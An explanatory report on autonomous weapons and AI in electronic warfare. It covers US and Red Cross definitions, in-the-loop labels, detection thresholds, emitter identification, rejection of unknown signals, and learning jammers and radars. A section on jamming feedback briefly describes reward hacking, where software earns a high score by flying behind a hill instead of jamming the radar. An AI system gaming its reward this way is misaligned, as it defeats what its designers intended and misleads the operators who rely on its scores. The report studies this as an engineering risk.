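# Autonomous weapons and AI in electronic warfare: what machines decide and what operators decide

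## What electronic warfare and autonomous weapons are

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, to disrupt an opponent's sensing and communication, and to protect one's own. It mainly uses radio and radar waves, but also infrared and visible light. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Neither requires artificial intelligence, since armies jammed radios and laid mines decades before neural networks existed.

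Most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous radio link to a person who steers them, identifies the target and gives the order to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls this link a tether and says that most of these machines fall out of the sky or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Armed forces that want their weapons to keep working under jamming therefore have a reason to move decisions from the operator to the machine.

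### Radio, radar and jamming

A radio link needs a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other that can pick out the transmitter's signal from everything else arriving at its antenna. A radar does both jobs. It sends out a pulse, receives the echo and calculates the distance from the delay. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after 100 millionths of a second has travelled 30 kilometres, and the object is 15 kilometres away.

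In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture for aerospace and radar engineers, Haigh (2026) distinguishes radio jammers, which overpower a transmission, from radar jammers, which try to confuse the returning echo. A radar jammer can bury the echo in noise or add false echoes that make the radar show objects that aren't there. Distance often favours the jammer because a radar pulse weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while the jammer's signal makes the trip only once.

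Haigh compares electronic warfare to a cocktail party, with many conversations going on in one room. Armed forces divide electronic warfare into three branches, and the comparison also fits these, though each has a closer civilian counterpart.

Electronic support means listening for signals and identifying what sent them. An emitter is anything that sends out radio energy, such as a radar, a radio or a drone's control link. A motorist's radar detector performs electronic support when it picks up a police speed gun and sounds a warning, without transmitting anything. Electronic attack means jamming or deceiving, as when a prison drowns out the signals that smuggled mobile phones need. Electronic protection means resisting interference. Wireless headphones do this when they hop between channels and avoid the ones that a neighbour's Wi-Fi has filled. Headphones only have to deal with crowding,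 while a military radio has to deal with an opponent who may follow it from channel to channel. Haigh draws a similar line between adaptive radios and radars, which handle difficult conditions, and adaptive electronic warfare systems, which handle opponents.

### Deciding that something is there

Before software can identify a signal or respond to it, a detector has to determine whether one is present. Every receiver picks up noise from its own circuits and its surroundings, and this noise sometimes spikes. Detectors therefore usually apply a threshold, raising an alarm when a reading exceeds it and ignoring readings below it.

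Two probabilities describe how well this works. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a signal is present, and the false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when there is only noise. Suppose noise readings follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a signal raises the mean to d. For a threshold t, the false-alarm probability is 1 − Φ(t) and the detection probability is 1 − Φ(t − d), where Φ(x) is the share of noise readings below x. The results below are for d = 3 and a receiver that takes 1,000 readings a second.

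| Threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | False alarms per second in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 16% | 159 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 23 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.003% | 0.03 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed signals, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a larger d, which means a better receiver, a longer observation or a stronger signal.

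The trade-off is worse when real signals are rare. If one reading in a thousand contains a real signal, a million readings at threshold 2 produce about 840 true alarms and 22,700 false ones, so fewer than 4 alarms in 100 are real. At threshold 3 there are 500 true alarms and about 1,350 false ones, but the detector misses half of the real signals. The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. A crew may tolerate many false missile warnings to avoid missing a real one, but the same false-alarm rate would be intolerable in a weapon that fires on every alarm. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision to use force, perhaps months before anyone fires.

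### From finding a target to assessing the attack

Detection begins a sequence, often called the kill chain, that military planners divide into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find is to notice that something is there, and to fix is to establish where it is. To track is to update an estimate of its position, motion and identity with each new reading. To target is to choose that object for attack and match it with an effector, which is anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, missile, jammer or laser. To engage is to fire or transmit, and to assess is to find out whether it worked.

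The sequence applies to jamming as well as shooting. Haigh maps the same six steps to the functions of a radio system, where electronic support assesses the situation and electronic attack and protection provide the response. The system then compares the expected and observed effects.

Engineers can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people. In Ukraine, software does much of the finding and some of the steering, while a person does the targeting. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine there, and a battlefield management system called Delta combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and civilian reports into a shared picture. Sending one small drone against one target still typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who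 prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage.

For this reason, calling a whole weapon "autonomous" is not very informative unless the reader knows which steps the word refers to. The CSIS paper, for example, says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia's V2U is the closest attempt. In a later passage, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" covers fewer steps than "end-to-end".

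### The American and Red Cross definitions

US policy defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets. The governing text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording has barely changed since the first version in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The definitions given here are from the January 2023 version.

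A semi-autonomous weapon, under the same directive, is one intended to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still acquire, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon in the last part of its flight. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group. If an operator instead sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a given model, the machine selects the targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

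An operator-supervised weapon is one whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes it as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because it still selects and attacks targets without further input from an operator.

The classification is less clear for "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch with no further help. Some lock on only in flight, then pursue what the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, finds in its field of view. The department still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The category therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as on how it works, because the same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded strait, could home in on a ship the crew had not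 selected.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (the law that limits how war is fought), uses a similar test but explains it from the user's side. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Sensor readings trigger the attack when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. The definition does not require AI and includes mines, because the weight of whatever passes over a mine can set it off.

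Both definitions would classify most weapons the same way, and both exclude a weapon that only steers itself towards a target someone has already chosen. They differ on mines, which the ICRC includes and the US directive excludes from its scope. The ICRC paper also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject.

CSIS challenges that last exclusion. It argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once will soon select and engage targets in the directive's sense, and that the definition should name such software along with the munition. The argument is strong where no person approves the software's choices, although the existing test arguably covers that case already if "weapon system" means the munition and its controlling software together. Where a person approves each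 choice, the issue is how good the approval is, and widening the definition would not settle that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite but concedes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion mostly uses other terms. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for a person's choice, "on the loop" when a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when it acts alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches these labels to semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons respectively. This differs slightly from the directive, which counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The labels are also less official than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its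 Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

Under US policy, the design of a weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control. A person can exercise the required judgment beforehand, when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a more demanding and disputed standard that a later section discusses.

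Labels such as "in the loop" do not show whether an operator has enough time, information and authority to supervise a system. A lack of any of these can leave the operator present but unable to supervise effectively. An operator with twenty minutes to consider a proposed target and one with four seconds are both in the loop, but only the first has time to look for contrary evidence. One operator may see live video and the history of the track, while another sees a red symbol that software has already labelled hostile. An operator may also have a stop button but be under standing orders not to press it without a superior's permission.

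The label can also change in mid-flight. A person who supervises a drone by radio is on the loop only while the radio works. If an opponent jams the link and the drone continues its attack, the person is out of the loop, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

### A gun, a missile and a jammer

A warship's last defence against missiles is its close-in gun. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and first detected five kilometres away arrives in under 17 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun's radar finds and tracks the missile, and its software checks the missile's speed and course against a profile, opens fire and observes the result. No person takes part in any of these steps. Under the US directive, the gun in this mode is an autonomous weapon, and an operator-supervised one if the crew can halt it in time. It is semi-autonomous in a mode where a sailor must choose each target.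 The ICRC lists close-in systems among the autonomous weapons already in service and notes that militaries have used them for years under human supervision.

A missile that a pilot fires at one particular ship is semi-autonomous in the American scheme, because people, with the help of sensors, have found and selected the ship, and the software steers. It falls outside the ICRC's definition, which does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as the relevant kind of autonomy. More advanced guidance does not change this, so a missile with a modern image-recognition network and a named target is less autonomous, in this sense, than a mine.

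Jammers are harder to classify. A jammer on an aircraft might pick up a radar signal, identify the radar, choose a response, transmit it and check whether the radar's behaviour has changed. As with the gun, no person takes part after activation, so the jammer is just as autonomous if the test is who does the selecting. A person would also have little time to step in. Haigh writes that such systems observe and decide in milliseconds or less, and that the goal is a system that works with minimal human supervision.

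Most definitions of autonomous weapons under debate still exclude jamming, because they concern weapons that kill or destroy. States hold their main talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a group whose title refers to lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes a weapon that engages and destroys its target. The ICRC refers to applying force, and its examples, from mines to loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike, all do physical damage. Jamming a radar does no physical damage, and the effect normally ends when the transmission stops.

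The American directive comes closest to including jammers. Like its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), it covers non-lethal and "non-kinetic" force, meaning force that works by something other than physical impact. An automatic jammer could therefore count as an autonomous weapon if jamming is force and the jammer is a weapon system; the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Even then, autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, in line with the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons, are exempt from the senior-level review that other new autonomous weapons must pass.

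It makes sense to treat a device that jams a radar more lightly than one that fires shells, but that distinction is based on immediate effects, and the later effects of jamming can kill people. A drone that loses its link over a town may come down there with its explosives on board, and a jammed radar gives no warning of the missile that the jamming hides.

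## How software detects and identifies radio signals

When a radar sweeps across an aircraft, the aircraft's receiver picks up a burst of pulses mixed with pulses from every other radar in range. Software makes a series of decisions to turn this mixture into a symbol with a name beside it on the crew's display, and an error in any of those decisions can result in a wrong name.

### From pulses to a name

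The receiver converts the voltage at its antenna into numbers and searches them for pulses. Noise levels change as the aircraft moves, so many detectors measure the noise around each reading and adjust the detection threshold to keep the false-alarm rate steady. Software then reduces each pulse to a short record called a pulse descriptor word. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) lists the five values in a standard record: arrival time, radio frequency, duration, direction of arrival and strength.

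The records form a single stream in order of arrival. The software next sorts them by source, which engineers call de-interleaving. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) and another every 700. The receiver records pulses at 0, 250, 950, 1,000, 1,650, 2,000, 2,350, 3,000 and 3,050 microseconds. The gaps between neighbouring pulses look irregular, but if the software measures the gap between every pair of pulses, it finds 700 four times and 1,000 three times. The only other gap it finds more than twice is 1,400, which is double 700. The software can then separate the two radars' pulses. This method works less well if a radar deliberately varies its intervals or the detector has missed some pulses.

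*Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual processing chain, in which software sets communication signals aside before this stage. Afterwards, the software summarises the pulses from each radar in what the paper calls an "emitter descriptor word". It compares that summary with the emitter library, a stored list of known signals, and a close match supplies the name on the display.

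No person could do the early steps fast enough. Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues write in *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a paper from the French defence company Thales, that a radar receiver can take in up to tens of millions of pulses a second where emitters are dense. At 10 million pulses a second, a person who spent one second on each pulse would need nearly four months without sleep to work through one second of signal. Thales therefore proposes giving operators a role only in later steps, away from the raw signal.

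### Why emitter libraries fall behind

People used to identify radio signals themselves. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, traces the practice back to Britain's Chain Home radar of 1938, which sent out 25 pulses a second. In the following decades, skilled operators measured signals by hand and searched printed tables for a match. Computers later took over the measuring, and files on the aircraft replaced the tables, but identification was still a "memory game", as the study calls it, of matching signals to stored records.

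Matching signals against a library suited radars whose circuits fixed the form of their signals. Changing the signal meant changing the hardware, so a library entry could stay valid for years. A software-defined radar can generate a waveform that nobody has recorded and then switch to another. Some radars spread their energy so thinly that their signals resemble noise, and others emit signals that resemble commercial communications. White, Jones and colleagues (2026) add in *BladeSEI* that a single software-defined set could imitate several radars at once, causing a receiver to count more emitters than there are.

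A library has no entry for a new waveform, and if the waveform resembles an existing entry, the software may return that entry's name. The files on US aircraft also hold prepared responses to known threats, so a wrong name can lead to a wrong response.

Vedula and colleagues asked the people who carry out updates how long each step takes. The fastest update is an emergency change for a single radar or jammer.

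| Step in a library update | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Real time to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Gather intelligence and describe the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the library update | Within 1 week | 6 months | The intelligence never turns up |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

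Even an urgent update for one known threat took weeks or months. Changing the receiver's software, rather than its library, could take nearly two years, largely because of testing. To avoid that wait, programmers sometimes put workarounds in the library, but these made later software changes harder.

The RAND team concluded that updates to counter the most adaptable radars would have to arrive in real time or within a few minutes. Automating one step would not achieve this, because the work would wait at the next step that needs a person. The interviews date from 2020 and 2021, when the Air Force was already planning faster software delivery, so some of these times may have fallen. Commercial suppliers seem to move faster. DroneShield (2026), an Australian maker of counter-drone equipment, presented its third-quarter software release as a response to drones whose signals shift across bands.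 But a release every three months is still slow when an owner can reprogram a transmitter between flights.

### What machine learning adds

A library entry lists measurements that an analyst has chosen, whereas a neural network learns from labelled examples and can pick up patterns that no analyst has written down. Neural networks can, for example, recognise a pulse's modulation, the pattern of frequency or phase changes inside it, which helps to identify the type of radar.

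*AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public test set of 30 modulation types at five noise levels. The signal-to-noise ratio ranges from +6 decibels (dB), where the signal is four times as strong as the noise, to −6 dB, where the noise is four times as strong. Five existing neural network designs tested on this set recognised frequency patterns more reliably than phase patterns, especially in heavy noise. Most earlier papers had reported accuracies above 90%, but on private datasets with only 5 to 14 types, so other researchers could neither check the results nor compare them fairly.

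Networks can also help sort pulses. Agnihotri and Kaur trained one to turn each pulse record into a point in an abstract space, with pulses from the same radar close together. A clustering algorithm then searches for dense groups of points. It doesn't need the number of radars or a name for each, so it can in principle group the pulses of a radar that no library contains.

The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned pulses and equals 1 when the sorting is perfect. The basic version of their system scored 0.83 on simulated streams from five radars. Removing 30% of the pulses lowered the score to 0.75, while adding 30% false pulses lowered it only to 0.81. At least for this sorter, missed pulses do more harm than false ones, which is an argument for a fairly low detection threshold.

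On a harder simulated dataset from the Alan Turing Institute, with about nine radars active at a time, the score fell to 0.58. The software found 19 groups on average, so an operator relying on it would have seen about twice as many radars as existed. Counting gaps, the traditional approach, scored 0.44. A conventional classifier with five fixed outputs also scored 0.58, so the study does not show that open-ended sorting is more accurate overall. Open-ended sorting does have the advantage of forming a new group when a new radar appears.

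Speed is another obstacle. The system processed about 15,000 pulses a second on a single Apple chip and would need to be roughly 650 times faster to handle 10 million. Clustering took 88% of the time, and the researchers expect faster hardware to help with that step. They also acknowledge that simulated pulses lack the receiver faults and reflections found in real recordings, most of which are secret.

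### Recognising an individual transmitter

Two radars of the same model may match the same library entry, but small differences between their components leave traces in their signals. Specific emitter identification uses these traces to tell the two apart. It could let a navy follow one ship's radar from day to day, or reveal that a familiar-looking signal comes from an impostor.

White and colleagues tested this on 12 software-defined radios from a single production batch. Each radio transmitted the same two radar-like pulses in a chamber that absorbs reflections. The radios were harder to tell apart because units from the same batch differed little, but a transmitter setting that exaggerated the differences in their filters made the task easier.

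The researchers then added artificial noise to the recordings. At 25 dB, where the signal is about 300 times as strong as the noise, their best network scored above 0.98 on a version of the F1 score that counts all 12 radios equally. At 10 dB, where the signal is ten times as strong, it scored 0.71 on one type of pulse and 0.57 on the other. At 0 dB, it did little better than guessing.

Even the high score is weak evidence of how well the network would identify the same radios a week later. The training and test pulses came from the same session and the same receiver channel, and the researchers kept whichever version of the network did best on the test pulses, which tends to inflate the score. A network trained this way may learn the quirks of the receiver or the day instead of the transmitter's own traces. The team also recorded pulses on a second day, on other receiver channels and from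 heated transmitters so that others could test for this, but left those tests to future work. According to *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, a page from the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, methods that work directly on waveforms are highly sensitive to changes in surroundings and hardware.

### A confident wrong name

All 12 radios in that test also appeared in the training data, but in the field some radios will be new to the software. Identifying known transmitters assumes that the list of transmitters is complete, so *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats detecting unknown ones as a separate task. Haigh notes that a trained machine learning model produces an answer for every input, including kinds of input absent from its training data, and that unexpected inputs are normal in radio.

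A small calculation shows how a confident error arises. Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on radars A, B and C. For each signal, the network computes a raw score for every radar, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages:

p(A) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + e^(score of C))

Now a fourth radar, D, comes into range. Its signal is not much like any of the three, but it is closest to A's, and the scores come out as 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives A 94%, B 5% and C 2%, after rounding. The percentages have to add up to 100, and there is no option for "none of these", so the 94% means only that A fits better than B and C do, not that there is a 94% chance that the signal comes from A.

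An operator cannot see this from the label. "A, 94%" seems to need no further checking, while "unknown" would have prompted caution. If A is a harmless weather radar and D guides missiles, the crew may ignore the signal that matters most. Courtat and colleagues describe the same weakness in conventional classifiers, which tend to return an answer, sometimes a wrong one, with misleading confidence.

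### Refusing to answer

The usual remedy is a rejection threshold, which lets the software label a signal "unknown" when it fits none of the known classes well enough. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), the network represents each signal as a point, and each known type of drone has a boundary around its points, set three standard deviations beyond their average distance from the centre. If the distances follow a bell curve, a known drone should fall outside its boundary fewer than three times in a thousand. Signals outside every boundary go into a pool, where a clustering algorithm searches for groups that might be new types.

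Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, use a classifier that can assign part of its evidence to "don't know". It compares a signal with stored examples of each class, and a signal far from all of them provides little evidence for any class. The classifier rejects any answer whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit. On simulated radar pulses at −20 dB, where the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, rejecting uncertain answers improved recall (here, the share of accepted signals that the classifier named correctly) by up to 46%.

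That gain comes with lower coverage, the share of all signals that the classifier accepts. Recall has to be read together with coverage, because a classifier that answered only the easiest one per cent of signals could have almost perfect recall and still be useless to a crew.

Suppose a receiver picks up 1,000 signals, 50 of them from unknown emitters, and the threshold rejects 86% of the unknown signals and 6% of the known ones. The software flags 43 unknown signals and misidentifies the other 7 as known emitters. It also flags 57 known signals, so more than half of the signals sent to the operator come from known emitters. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 7 missed signals but would also flag more known ones, the same trade-off as in detection.

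*IriSig-Spoof* (2026) describes a system trained on four days of genuine satellite signals, then tested on a fifth day's signals and on imitations from a transmitter absent from the training data. The scoring method that caught the most imitations rejected about 86% of them and accepted the rest as genuine. Another method identified the real satellites slightly more accurately, with 99.1% of accepted signals correct against 98.8%, but caught fewer imitations. High accuracy on known signals is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle unknown ones.

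A threshold may also fail to carry over to other equipment. Each receiver distorts signals in its own way, so changing receivers shifts both the known classes and the confidence scores. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that existing rejection methods may become unreliable under these shifts, and notes that most tests have used the same receiver or only mild changes. An air force that tunes a threshold on one aircraft would need to retest it on each of the others.

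### What people still decide

The crew cannot tell from an "unknown" label what a signal is or whether it is dangerous. Software can group similar unknown signals and show which known signals they most resemble, but someone still has to work out what sent the unknown ones, often using intelligence from outside the receiver.

Courtat and colleagues describe a system in which an aircraft returns from a mission with the signals it has identified and, separately, groups of signals that were absent from its training data. Before the next mission, operators check whether each group is a real new class, label it if they can and add it to the data for retraining. Com*, a Thales tool for communication signals, similarly marks an unregistered signal as unknown. It may suggest a few similar signals, and the operator decides whether any of them fits. An expert can then correct errors, group the signal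 with others and add it to the reference database.

Thales claims that Com* needs only a few examples of a new signal, and that its existing identifications do not get worse as the database grows. The company also claims that comparing signatures makes the tool "inherently protected against external attacks". Its paper gives no test results for these claims. The last is the hardest to accept, because an opponent could attack the comparison itself by imitating a stored signature.

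DroneShield makes a comparable claim for RfAI-3, a detection engine it announced in July 2026. According to its notice to investors, *Material Contracts, Product Release & Trading Update* (2026), conventional detectors can identify only drones that are already in a catalogue. RfAI-3 looks for any emission across a wide range of frequencies and compares it with signatures from earlier drones. Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection* reports that the operator gets a full classification if there is a match; otherwise, the software creates a new signature and shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment. The notice gives no detection or false-alarm rates, which matter a great deal for a device that reacts to unfamiliar signals in places full of phones and Wi-Fi.

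Deciding what enters the library has wider effects than identifying one signal in flight, because if an analyst mislabels a new signal, every aircraft that loads the update can repeat the error. Adding a class to a neural network can also make it worse at recognising old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Rabie and colleagues avoid this by reserving part of the network for each new batch of classes and leaving the earlier parts unchanged, but this also preserves any errors the network learned from wrong labels.

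Checking takes time and trained people, and Vedula and colleagues' interviewees thought there were too few specialists. Some intelligence updates took months to enter the Air Force's database. These delays create pressure to let systems learn new classes before anyone has checked them. Haigh proposes training most of a network before a mission and retraining only its last layer in flight, which needs far less data and computing. Thales also suggests that automatically retraining a small part of a model during a mission might be possible. Retraining in flight would bring the time needed for an update down from years to much closer to minutes, but if operators validated new classes only after landing, the aircraft would already have used them unchecked.

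## How software chooses a jamming response

Once an aircraft's software has identified a radar or marked it unknown, it has to choose whether and how to jam it. Haigh estimates that a single modern transceiver, a combined transmitter and receiver, has more than 1,000 settings that software can control. Nobody can try every combination, in flight or on the ground, so engineers have to narrow the choice.

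### Tables, planners and learners

The oldest design is a fixed table that pairs each known signal with a response engineers have already tested. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described this as the standard airborne method when it began work on a replacement. People can read every entry before take-off, so they know what the aircraft will transmit. But like the emitter library, a table handles unfamiliar radars poorly, and a simple one responds to each radar without accounting for the others.

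A planner also draws on approved responses, but it calculates which combination serves the mission best. Suppose three radars are tracking an aircraft whose jammer can handle two at a time. Mission staff have given a missile-guidance radar a weight of 10 and two search radars weights of 4 and 3. Tests suggest that the best approved responses to these radars work 60%, 90% and 50% of the time. Multiplying each weight by its success rate gives 6, 3.6 and 1.5, so the planner jams the missile radar and the first search radar. If the missile radar switches off, the planner recalculates. A course outline from the Association of Old Crows (2026), a professional body for electronic warfare, includes "anytime" methods for such problems, which keep improving a plan and can supply the best one found so far whenever time runs out.

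The planner uses the success rates that people set before the flight, whereas a learner revises them. In a podcast summarised in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh described the aim after a failure as "that didn't work – do something else next time". Some learners choose only from an approved list, but others can construct signals that nobody has individually approved, which makes those learners much harder to supervise.

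| Design | What people settle before the flight | What software settles in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | The response to each known signal | Which entry matches |
| Planner | Approved responses, expected success rates, the weight of each threat | Which responses to use, against which emitters and when |
| Learner | Starting estimates, the score to maximise, the limits | The planner's choices, plus new success rates and sometimes new responses |

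Haigh calls a system cognitive only if it learns after deployment, and advises engineers to work towards this ability in small steps. Many systems may never need it. If a jammer encounters only familiar radars, learning after deployment improves it little and makes it harder to test.

### One pass through the loop

Haigh describes a loop that a cognitive system repeats throughout a mission, with each pass taking seconds or less. The software first updates its estimate of which emitters are active, what they are doing and what they may do next. It then chooses a response and transmits. It also needs a prediction to test, such as that the radar will stop tracking the aircraft within a few seconds.

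The software then uses the receiver's data to compare the response's actual effect with the predicted one. Electronic warfare specialists call this battle damage assessment. If the radar carries on as before, the software lowers its estimate of how well that response works and plans again. According to JED, Haigh considers this continuous checking critical and says that armed forces have historically been poor at it.

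An early mistake can cause errors in later steps. Suppose the software mistakes radar D for radar A, sends the response meant for A and observes no effect. It then records that A's response failed, even though the radar was D. When A appears an hour later, the software may pass over a response that would have worked.

### Learning from very few trials

Engineers usually set out the learning problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state s is the situation, such as which radars are active and what they are doing. An action a is something the system can do, including staying silent. The reward r is a number that measures how well the action turned out. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

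r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. People set the software's goal by choosing the reward.

A stripped-down case has one unchanging radar, a few possible responses and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Let p be the unknown share of attempts in which a response works. Before any trial, a uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate for p of

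(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

A response that has worked once in one trial therefore scores 2/3, and one that has worked once in five trials scores 2/7. An untried response scores 1/2, so the software chooses it over the response with four failures.

The average doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A response with one success in one trial and a response with 67 successes in 100 trials both score exactly 2/3, so a planner that uses only the average would treat them alike. Yet there is a 25% chance that the first response works less than half the time, compared with less than one in a thousand for the second.

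Software that always picks the highest-scoring response may settle on a mediocre option and never try a better one. It has to experiment to find better responses, and a failed experiment against a missile radar can get an aircraft shot down. Haigh warns that rare radar modes "may be lethal before we have multiple observations". Haigh proposes combining data with physics and engineering knowledge, so that a few measured results can support estimates for combinations nobody has tried. In one example, a handful of direct measurements are used to estimate how well nine countermeasures would work in each of six environments. This makes learning faster, but any error in the engineers' assumptions will also affect the estimates.

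### The result a jammer seldom sees

All of this assumes that the jammer can detect whether it has succeeded. Jamming succeeds when the radar's crew loses the aircraft, but that shows only on a screen in the opponent's control room. The jammer has only its receiver, and its own transmission may drown out the radar's signals. DARPA's programme for countering adaptive radars therefore judged success from "over-the-air observable threat behaviors", meaning changes in what the radar transmits.

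Visible changes in a radar's signal are an unreliable measure of whether jamming worked. Suppose response X blinds the radar in six attempts out of ten, but the radar visibly changes its signal in only two of those six. Response Y never blinds the radar but provokes a visible change in five attempts out of ten. If the software counts visible changes as successes, X scores (2 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.25, and Y scores 0.5. The software therefore chooses Y, even though it never works, and more trials of the same kind would only add evidence for that choice.

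Engineers can correct for this if they know how often the visible sign appears after a success and after a failure. Measuring that requires tests on the radar itself, and engineers don't have a new radar to test. An opponent who suspects that the jammer is learning can also mislead it by reacting to useless responses and ignoring effective ones. The software should therefore change its estimates slowly when the evidence is indirect, and people should compare its conclusions with other sources, such as a second aircraft's sensors or intelligence gathered after the mission.

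A badly chosen reward can also lead to reward hacking, a topic in the Association of Old Crows course. The software gets a high score without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, if the score rises whenever a radar's signal disappears, the software can score as well by flying behind a hill as by jamming the radar.

### Radars that learn to resist jamming

A radar resisting jamming gets much better feedback than the jammer does, because after each pulse it can measure how clearly the echo stands out from noise and interference. This may help explain why machine learning has produced striking results in defending against jamming, at least in simulation.

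In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and picks one of three frequencies for each part, giving 81 patterns. The jammer tries to transmit on the same frequencies. The researchers counted how many pulses the radar needed before its echo was consistently about twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined.

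Their main baseline was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) → r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available in it. The researchers compared this network with an algorithm that models the jammer from its past behaviour.

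| Simulated jammer | Pulses needed by the deep Q-network | Pulses needed with a model of the jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of jamming patterns | 40,000 | 8 |
| Fixed rule based on the radar's last two pulses | 200,000 | 1,200 |
| Partly random rule based on the last two pulses | 1.2 million | 2,200 |

The simulated radar sent 1,000 pulses a second, so the last row equates to 20 minutes for the Q-network and about two seconds for the faster method. The faster method is possible because the radar can detect which frequencies the jammer used and calculate what each of the 81 patterns would have scored, whereas the Q-network learns only from the pattern it tried. A jammer can't observe the radar's reception in a comparable way. The faster method also assumes that the jammer follows a stable rule based on recent pulses, but a jammer that was learning at the same time would keep changing its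 rule.

In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) combined recognising the type of jamming with choosing a radar signal to counter it, two tasks that researchers often treat separately. On simulated signals with three types of jamming, their network recognised the type 95.45% of the time, compared with 91.70% to 93.69% for three existing methods. These figures come from the paper's results table and don't match the gains stated in its abstract.

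A deep Q-network then chose the radar's signal. For noise jamming, the network gained 30 points when the radar escaped and lost 100 when the jamming covered the radar's signal completely. Its rewards settled after about 600 training rounds for all three types of jamming. With SARSA, an older learning method, rewards settled after about 800 rounds for noise jamming and never settled for the other two types. But the simulated jammers kept copying the frequency the radar had used a moment earlier. An engineer could probably write a good rule by hand for jammers this predictable, and the study didn't compare the network with such a rule.

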